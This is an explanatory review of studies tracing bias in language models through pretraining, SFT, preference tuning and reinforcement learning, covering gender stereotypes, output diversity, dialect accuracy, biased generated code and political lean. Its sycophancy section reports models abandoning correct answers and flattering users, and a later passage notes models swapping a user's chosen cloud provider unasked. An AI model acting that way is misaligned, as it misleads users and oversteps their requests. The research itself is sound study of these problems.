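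Probability tests can miss changes in what a model writes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters had been women, the share would have risen to 70%, 73% and 76% after these stages. The base model's stereotypes about which jobs are for women persisted despite this general rise.

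Simple word counts in the instruction data can't explain the rise. Words for women outnumber words for men by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appear in the data mainly with men. The instruction data might still have contributed in another way, such as through the names its teacher models gave to invented characters. Part of the first increase may also come from the prompts, since the base model was given an unfinished description to continue and the later versions were given an instruction.

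Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is a bias toward the user's views. Researchers often blame it on preference tuning, because people like responses that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tests that explanation on three model families. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each training stage.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
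|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or reassures when giving advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
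| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in flattering advice, the most open-ended of the three tests, had happened by the end of SFT. But Olmo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came from reinforcement learning, and SmolLM3's came from an extra stage of training before SFT.

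These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. The teacher models that wrote much of the SFT data had themselves been preference-tuned, so they could have passed on people's preference for agreement. Yang and colleagues say they cannot exclude this possibility because the teachers' training data is private.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found a sharper change at SFT. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer must be C. In Olmo 2, the share of correct answers that the cues overturned rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The cues also affected three other base models far less than their tuned versions. The contrast with the high base scores in Yang and colleagues' first test may arise because users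 in that test objected repeatedly over several turns. In ordinary text, people who are challenged that often tend to back down, and a base model may do the same.

A bias can also arise after SFT. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct to preference tuning and finds no change at SFT. A sister model went through the same stages but never developed the preference. Its preference data ranked answers to reasoning problems instead of chat responses, so the content of the data seems to have mattered more than the training method.

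### How the findings fit together

Studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose two base models have no bias, and tuning on any dataset moves the first model's bias score to 0.3 and the second's to −0.3. Someone who compared each base model with its tuned version, as Bladon and Bent did, would conclude that post-training created the bias. Someone who swapped the datasets would find that the base model determined the result. Both would be right, and the belief-bias scores of Olmo and T5 come close to this example.

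How much of the bias comes from pretraining also depends on the type of bias. Post-training data contains many examples of how to treat a user and how to handle a contested question, but probably few about which national flag is best. Ryan and colleagues' explanation for the country rankings, that a model keeps its base model's tendencies wherever later training contains nothing that would change them, may therefore apply more widely. Even where post-training does change the answers, it may be modifying an existing bias, since most of the base models that Ceron and colleagues tested already leaned left.

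Studies that compare only a base model with a finished chat model also treat SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as one step, though company policy can influence any of them. If a company doesn't want its model to criticize a government, it can write uncritical responses for SFT, tell raters to prefer them, or reward them in reinforcement learning. The finished model might behave the same way in each case.

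A base model may also have been trained on instruction data, so a bias it already has could come partly from that data. Olmo 3's developers mixed some into late pretraining, and Alibaba used earlier chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining text and write part of it. Alibaba's use of chat models might explain why Qwen's base model followed misleading cues more often than its chat version, unlike the other four base models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different versions of a pretraining collection that normally includes Flan, an instruction dataset. Leaving Flan out lowered the overall stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

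## Why would open-ended tasks show more bias than tasks with one right answer?

When a task has one right answer, training can correct habits that lead the model to wrong ones. Open-ended tasks often provide no such correction, so the habits the model learned from its data determine what it writes, and preference tuning may then exaggerate them. There is some evidence for each step of this argument. But training makes answers to maths and programming problems more alike by about as much as it does stories, and more similar answers are not necessarily more biased.

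### Many acceptable answers

When an instruction asks for the product of 17 and 24, every good response in the instruction data ends in 408. The wording can vary, but the answer has no skew for the model to learn. If a later stage of training rewards correct answers, it rewards 408 in any wording.

A short story about a nurse can be equally good whether the nurse is a woman or a man, so a rater who cares only about quality has no reason to prefer either. Nothing then corrects the proportions the model learned from its data. If 60% of the nurses in the SFT stories are women, about 60% of the nurses in the model's stories should be too.

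The same argument applies to the unchecked parts of a closed task, such as the names of sample customers in a program.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used three large opinion surveys to test how closely SFT reproduces the variety in its data. They fine-tuned four small chat models on real people's answers, then calculated how often two answers to the same question would match. With two options chosen 60% and 40% of the time, for example, the chance of a match is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had match rates typically within 10% of the human rate.

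Smaller datasets were less reliable. One model started close to the human rate on an American survey, but rose to 2.2 times that rate early in training before falling back. The measure also can't show which answer is more common, since a model whose nurses were 60% men would score 0.52 as well. Still, the experiment suggests that SFT on enough data need not exaggerate a skew.

### How preference tuning can sharpen a habit

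Preference tuning usually rewards the responses that raters prefer and penalizes the model for moving far from where it started. For a given prompt, it looks for the probabilities π that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here y is a possible response, r(y) is its reward, and π₀(y) is its probability under the earlier model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

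*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the proof introduces a multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

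Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, is designed to reach a solution of the same form without training a separate reward model.

Suppose the earlier model answers 17 × 24 with 398 in 70% of cases and with the correct answer, 408, in only 30%. If the right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 22,000. The model then gives it 99.99% of the time. Two nurse stories of equal quality earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the 60-to-40 split between them doesn't change.

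Raters may not be so neutral. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people reward familiar text as well as good text, and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

where r_true is the response's actual quality and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. (They also include a noise term, which is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out.) Substituting this into the solution gives

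$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good responses, the last factor is the same, so training raises each old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α/β is 2, the power is 3, and the share of women among the nurses rises from 60% to 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 77%. If the software always picks the most likely answer instead of choosing partly at random, the share rises to 100%.

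The table shows how the share of the more common option changes with its starting value and with α/β.

| Share after SFT | α/β = 0 | α/β = 1 | α/β = 2 | α/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 92% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The same preference for familiar responses also works against the right answer to 17 × 24, because 398 was the more familiar response. But with α/β at 2, the model would still answer 408 about 99.9% of the time, because the reward for being right far outweighs that preference. The nurse story has no such reward to offset it.

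Only the penalty preserves any variety in the model's responses. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without it, a model trained to maximize reward would give only the response the majority prefers, even if that majority is slim. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

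The algebra in the nurse example is correct, but the example applies the power to groups of responses, when it actually applies to individual responses. Sharpening therefore favors the most common single story, even if that story is about the less common group. Suppose the 60% of stories about women consists of six stories at 10% each, while the 40% about men is a single story. Cubing gives each of the six a weight of 0.001 and the single one 0.064, so the share of stories about women falls from 60% to about 9%.

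The derivation also uses one model both as the starting point and as the measure of what raters find familiar. In practice, preference tuning usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, while the base model may be a better measure of what raters find familiar. Suppose 80% of the base model's nurses were women and SFT had brought the share down to 60%. With α/β at 2, the odds of a nurse being a woman after preference tuning would be 1.5 × 4², or 24 to 1, which is a share of 96%. Preference tuning could therefore bring back a stereotype that better instruction data had reduced.

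### Do raters favor the familiar?

The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each response was by its probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. A response's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other response than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

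They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked whether five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability. The models did so in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Most of these figures are well above 50%, but the lowest is within the margin of error of 50%. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the judgments.

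However, a rambling or clumsy response is both less probable and less helpful than a clear one, even when both are equally correct. Part of raters' estimated preference for familiar text may therefore be a preference for clear writing. The test also doesn't show that raters prefer stories with female nurses.

The estimates are also hard to apply to the nurse example because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, a 60–40 split between two one-token answers would become 94–6. In a 200-token story, changing one token changes the average only 1/200 as much, so the same values would raise the share of women from 60% to just 60.3%. An α/β of 2 is therefore only illustrative.

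Language models now supply many preference ratings, but training may not increase their preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two small models, Olmo 2 and Zephyr, from the base version through SFT and DPO. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other model's versions. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base version's for Olmo 2, and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Yet when the judges were asked which of two stories was better, training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the study could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

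Nearly all of that drop in surprise occurred during SFT, before any rater had compared two responses. DPO made each family's stories more predictable to its own final model but not to the outside model. If raters' preferences were the main cause of sameness, DPO should have had a larger effect.

### Measuring output diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined where in training a model's answers lose their variety. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and compared them in four ways.

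Lexical diversity counts the distinct words and short phrases in the 16 answers, with an adjustment for length. Semantic diversity, their main measure, concerns meaning. Software turns each answer into an embedding and compares every pair:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

K is the number of answers and eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. With 16 answers, the formula averages the cosines of 120 pairs and subtracts the result from 1. A score near 0 means the answers have about the same content. The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. Its agreement with semantic diversity is therefore not separate evidence.

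To measure logical diversity, a classifier predicts whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, a score of 1 means they are neutral on balance, and a higher score means contradictions outweigh implications.

Measures of lexical and semantic diversity can give opposite results. In story writing, one of the final models used more varied words than the base model, but its stories were more similar to each other. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

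### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, all descended from the same base model. They follow three training paths:

- **Think:** SFT on about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct:** SFT on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, followed by the same two kinds of training.
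- **RL-Zero:** reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

The table gives the base model's semantic diversity on each of the 15 tasks and the percentage of that diversity lost on the first two paths. For the Think models, the researchers removed the written-out reasoning before measuring.

| Task | Base score | Think, lost by end of SFT | Think, lost in total | Instruct, lost by end of SFT | Instruct, lost in total |
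|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 56% | 63% | 49% | 63% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 75% | 78% | 65% | 78% |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 52% | 48% | 61% | 65% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 56% | 54% | 47% | 65% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 66% | 79% | 8% | 67% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 80% | 80% | 37% | 82% |
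| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 70% | 67% | 20% | 74% |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 53% | 54% | 24% | 41% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 45% | 44% | 51% | 56% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 64% | 70% | 39% | 55% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 | 63% | 57% | 10% | 61% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 46% | 38% | 9% | 49% |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 73% | 72% | 73% | 77% |
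| Writing programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 72% | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 60% | 62% | 9% | 74% |
| Average | 0.323 | 62% | 62% | 38% | 66% |

PRISM, which is full of questions about values, lost 78% on both paths. Karouzos and colleagues describe value-laden tasks as the worst affected on the Think path, although summaries of XSum news articles lost slightly more than PRISM, and WildBench, which they also count as value-laden, lost only 48%.

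The first four tasks in the table are the most open-ended. On the Think path, training reduced their diversity by 61% on average, the same as for the six maths and programming tasks. On the Instruct path, the reduction was 68% for the open-ended tasks and 65% for the maths and programming tasks. Open-ended answers had more variety to begin with, so similar percentage losses meant a larger absolute loss.

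The loss of variety matters less in tasks with one right answer, because some of it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. On the school maths problems, about half of the base model's answers were right, compared with 93% of the final Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by also measuring diversity among correct answers alone. In maths, they attribute 57% to 64% of the loss to correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest to the removal of wrong ones. (Their scores for the final Think model imply a higher share, about 70%.) On HumanEval, correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the loss.

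Nobody can mark stories or opinions right or wrong in the same way, so the study can't show how much of the 78% was worth keeping. A base model sometimes rambles or goes off topic, and the measure counts that as variety. A model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, was 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and 2.6 for 16 from either final model.

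Having one right answer also limits bias only if training rewards that answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of the 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

Even when training rewards right answers, it can favor one correct solution over another. On the Instruct path, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity in school maths. The formula given earlier would preserve the balance between equally good solutions, but it assumes that training penalizes moving away from the earlier model, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no such penalty. The formula also assumes that the model can represent the ideal probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations with very simple models that could not represent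 them. For all eight random starting models, the variety of valid outputs fell toward zero as training pushed their share toward 100%.

### Did the instruction data cause the loss?

On the Think path, SFT is the only step between the base model and the version that lost 62% of its diversity, so training on the SFT data caused the loss. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that relying on two teachers was the reason. If the teachers' responses were already much alike, the responses of a student that matched them would be too. This fits the survey experiment, in which SFT moved the variety of a model's responses toward that of its training data.

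The comparison with the Instruct path seems to support this explanation, since SFT on broader data left a diversity loss of only 38%. However, the Instruct SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, rather than from the base model, and typically restored about 40% of the diversity already lost. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, because the Instruct data leaves out the reasoning and adds examples of calling software functions. The number of teachers is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the difference. To test it, researchers would need to train the same base model separately on data from two teachers and from ten, using the same prompts.

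DPO then removed another 23% of the base model's diversity on the Instruct path but only 4% on the Think path. Karouzos and colleagues believe the Think model had little diversity left to lose. Both paths ended at similar levels, so broader instruction data may delay the loss without preventing it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, so which training stage reduces diversity seems to depend on the model and its data.

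The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they answered only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems correctly, and a judge did not prefer their stories to the base model's.

### When sameness is not bias

None of these measures detects unfairness. A model that tells everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance shows no diversity but treats people well. Another model could write a hundred stories with different plots, settings and endings in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man. It would score well on semantic diversity because the embeddings reflect the whole story, and the characters' gender is a small part of it.

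Sharpening can even reduce a stereotype. Suppose the immigrant is a criminal in 30% of a model's stories about an immigrant. If the stories are otherwise equally likely and equally good, an α/β of 2 cuts that share to 7%. Sharpening makes the more common portrayal even more common, so it worsens bias only when that portrayal is the biased one.

Logical diversity on the PRISM questions fell only from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in the final Think model and 0.95 in the final Instruct model, so the 78% loss there is not a 78% loss of viewpoints. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, although Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether that reflected a range of opinions or incoherence. Their measures capture only statistical spread, which they distinguish from the presence of different perspectives. To find out whose views had disappeared,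 researchers would need to label the position each answer takes, as IssueBench does, for both the base and final models.

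## Are mathematics and programming spared?

Mathematics and programming are only partly spared. A user's gender or nationality seems to make little difference to whether a recent model solves a self-contained problem. But models have made more mistakes when a problem was written in African American English or set in an unfamiliar culture. The programs they write to judge people also often take sex or race into account for no good reason. The studies that found these effects did not trace them to instruction data.

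### Comparing tasks directly

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) relied on this feature to compare bias across tasks. They had six of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, answer the first messages of real conversations as if the users had different names. They sorted the messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and used up to 20,000 messages per task.

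GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers, one to a user with a woman's name and one to a user with a man's, without being told which was which. It judged whether the difference fit a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would stereotypically go to a woman. Some pairs fit a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the rate that matched one.

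In a random sample of conversations, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

This supports the contrast between open-ended and closed tasks, but the measure makes that result more likely. The answer to a sum has little room for a stereotype, and the measure doesn't count a wrong answer as one. Eloundou and colleagues also compared the accuracy and clarity of GPT-4o mini's answers and found no significant differences by gender or race, but only for conversations in general, not for maths or code. There was one faint sign of a difference in technical help. When GPT-4o had to pick which of two answers simplified implementation details, it picked the one to the woman in 51.2% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. People might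 not notice such a small gap, and their judgments agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's on a similar question about simple language.

For 19 tasks, including solving maths problems and debugging code, the researchers also tested four models after SFT but before reinforcement learning. The bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished models. For example, when asked "What is 44:4" before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that the answer was 11. This illustrates how training that rewards the right answer could remove a stereotype along with a mistake, though one pair of answers proves little. The comparison shows that the bias was present by the end of SFT, but not whether the instruction data or pretraining caused it.

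OpenAI now uses a harder version of this test. According to the company's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, it consists of over 600 prompts, such as a request for a fairytale, chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI divides the result by ten to allow for the prompts' difficulty. The adjusted scores were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, so the bias has persisted without a clear trend. The system card for GPT-5.6 reports the same test. Both cards give only one overall score per model, so they don't show whether stories still produce more bias than maths.

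### Wrong answers that depend on the group

If a model gets the same problem wrong more often for some people than for others, the difference is hard to justify, because the right answer is the same for everyone. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using 1,055 programming-contest problems. Some prompts contained only the problem. Others also included one of 18 descriptions of the developer the model was helping, which combined nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and experience (one year or seven). The researchers checked every program with hidden tests.

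Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems without a description and between 64.0% and 67.4% with one. The apparent harm from all 18 descriptions could be the result of one lucky run without a description, because the researchers compared them all with that same run. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the 3.6-point drop for an Indian non-binary junior developer was statistically significant.

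The differences between groups were smaller still. Averaged over the other traits, Gemini's scores differed by at most 0.3 points between genders, 0.8 between nationalities and 1.1 between junior and senior developers. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 3.4 to 5.7 points higher with every description than without one. However, the researchers left out a fifth of its answers, mostly to hard problems, because the model ran out of space before finishing them. The results suggest that an irrelevant description can affect accuracy, but not that the models consistently serve one group worse.

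Older models did worse when they were asked to play a member of a group themselves. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested four models on 24 sets of reasoning problems, using 19 such personas that covered race, gender, religion, disability and politics. Gupta and colleagues report that 80% of the personas produced measurable bias in ChatGPT-3.5. Sometimes the model declined to answer, and sometimes the bias appeared only as lower scores. A model playing a six-year-old might reasonably fail at algebra, but a character's race or religion doesn't justify a wrong answer. The newer test doesn't show whether this problem has gone away, because its prompts described the user rather than assigning the model an identity.

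Dialect can also affect accuracy. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of over 1,200 problems in algorithms, maths and logic, each in Standard English and African American English. People rewrote the problems, and both versions of each have the same known answer. Common tests such as GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems, are in Standard English only, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model serves speakers of other dialects equally well.

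*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found lower accuracy for African American English, and differences in the sophistication of the models' reasoning. The gaps persisted even though larger models and better training had improved reasoning overall. Some of these errors may come from misunderstanding the question rather than from faulty reasoning, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

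Models can also do worse on a maths problem when its cultural setting changes, though setting should matter even less than dialect, since the numbers and the language can stay the same. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) describes GSM8K's problems as rooted in Western culture. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) changed their settings to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Somalia, the Solomon Islands and Suriname. A problem about sharing a pizza might become one about sharing a local dish. All the models did better on the originals. Accuracy fell less for Haiti and Moldova than for the other four countries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen 2.5 32B had the smallest drops, while smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B had much larger ones.

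Culture may not explain the whole drop. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and models may have seen its problems in training, so any rewriting could make them harder, even swapping one American name for another. Prior exposure wouldn't easily explain why models did worse on the versions adapted to Pakistan than on those adapted to Moldova, though. The drop was smallest for the strongest models of the time, so it has probably shrunk since, at least for problems as easy as these.

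### Open choices inside a program

A program can pass all its tests and still contain choices that nobody checked, some of them minor. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the prompts were in English, but about two-thirds of Gemini's outputs contained a greeting such as "Hola", "Olá" or "Namaste", and a third contained at least four words in the developer's supposed native language. The researchers had compared five ways of describing the developer and chosen the one that produced the most references of this kind, so ordinary use probably produces fewer.

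The choice of which facts about a person to use matters more. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 343 programming tasks about decisions such as admission to university, licences and social benefits. In one task, the model received a person's gender, religion, subject studied and communication skills, and had to write a function that selected people suited to journalism. One biased program required a journalism degree and excluded transgender people.

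The researchers tested for such rules by creating imaginary people who were identical except for one trait, running the program on each, and checking whether the results differed. This is a paired-prompt test applied to the program instead of the model. In the worst case, 60.6% of the programs that ran were biased.

Earlier work had found the same problem. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, 2023) reported gender bias in 13% to 49% of the code from five models, including GPT-4. Liu and colleagues (2023) asked models to complete functions that took ethnicity as an input and had names such as "find_disgusting_people". The study shows what a model can be led to write, but few programmers would make such a request.

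*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models write less biased code when they reason first. Nine open models wrote functions that scored job candidates, university applicants or patients awaiting treatment. Each prompt included an unbiased function as an example, and the information about each person included relevant facts, such as grades or symptoms, and traits such as sex, race and income. Software searched each program for rules that gave some groups more points than others. The bias rate is the share of programs with such a rule. The last column of the table shows how reasoning changed the score from PyLint, a tool that checks code for errors and poor style.

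| Model | Bias rate without reasoning | Bias rate with reasoning | Change in code quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 | 0.21 | −70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.18 | −66% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.56 | 0.07 | −44% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.56 | 0.36 | −24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.51 | −6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.65 | 0.58 | +2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 0.47 | 0.46 | +6% |
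| Qwen 3 14B | 0.71 | 0.59 | +35% |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.40 | −18% |

On average, reasoning reduced the bias rate from 0.64 to 0.40. But the four models with the largest reductions are also the four whose code got much worse. A broken or unfinished function may contain no rule about sex or race because it contains few rules of any kind, and this method would count it as unbiased. Among the other five models, the average bias rate fell only from 0.61 to 0.56.

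This may also explain why Rabbi and colleagues found instead that prompting models to reason step by step increased bias. They counted only programs that ran, so a model could not improve its score by writing broken code. But the two studies also used different tasks and models, and nobody has tested this explanation.

Careful reasoning doesn't always carry over into the code. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model's reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging any group of applicants to a teacher-training course, but the model then wrote a function that gave an extra point to anyone who was male or from a minority. Bias was most common in the medical task, at 0.81 without reasoning and 0.54 with it.

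A rule can use sex or age without being biased. A program that invites people for breast screening, for example, should use both. Listing race among the inputs may also imply that the code should use it, and a human programmer might read the task the same way. But neither explanation applies if a model is asked only to score job candidates and writes a function that adds points for being male. That rule would apply to everyone the finished software assessed.

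Some hidden choices favor particular companies. Suppose a user asks for a program that turns speech into text. Google, Amazon and several smaller firms sell services that would do the job, and the program would pass the same tests with any of them. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined which providers' services models use in such programs. It also documents cases in which a model asked to modify existing code replaced one provider's service with another's. A sensible programmer might choose the most popular service because it has the best documentation, so a preference alone doesn't prove bias. Switching providers when the user asked for some other change is harder to defend, since the user could end up paying a company they didn't choose.

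Mathematics also involves open-ended choices, mostly when a model writes problems instead of solving them. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) audits word problems that models had adapted for other languages and regions. It cites earlier work in which models writing for Arab settings added inappropriate details, such as references to alcohol. A word problem with such details could still have correct arithmetic.

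### Is instruction data the cause?

Instruction data is a plausible cause of all these effects, but most of the studies tested finished models, so they could not separate its effects from those of pretraining data. Popular cloud services, for example, presumably appear more often than obscure ones in both.

Bias in generated programs may come from outside the programming examples. According to Gupta and colleagues, Liu's team noted that datasets for training models to write code consist mostly of problems about algorithms and data structures, with few references to people, yet their models still wrote biased programs. So even if Qin and colleagues are right that data bias is less severe in programming, the resulting programs may not be fair. A model writing a hiring function can draw on everything it has learned about jobs and people, most of which did not come from programming exercises.

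Fine-tuning data can also make accuracy less equal between groups, even on tasks with a right answer. This happened for American and Indian players in Ryan and colleagues' word-guessing game, and for men and women in Li and colleagues' test of naming professions. Neither task involved maths or code.

The contrast between closed and open-ended tasks therefore holds best for a narrow set of problems that are written in Standard English, have a familiar setting, and are solved for a user who needs only the answer. Much programming falls outside that set. For example, a function that ranks job applicants has to run without errors, but it is closer to written advice about whom to hire.

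Correctness tests would miss most of these biases. Rabbi and colleagues point out that HumanEval and MBPP, two common programming tests, do not check whether code treats groups equally. A hiring function that gives men an extra point would pass unless a test compared two applicants who differed only in sex. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests would reward the biased function as much as a fair one.

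## What biases appear in answers, advice and recommendations?

Recent chat models often give one-sided answers to American political questions, usually favoring the left. They also refuse requests to criticize some governments more often than others, tend to advise keeping existing policies, and blame men more than women for the same conduct. Researchers found nearly all of these biases in finished commercial models, so instruction data is a plausible cause that has rarely been proven.

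### American political questions

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six chat models political questions and checked whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
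| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Even Arya, which the right-wing social media platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

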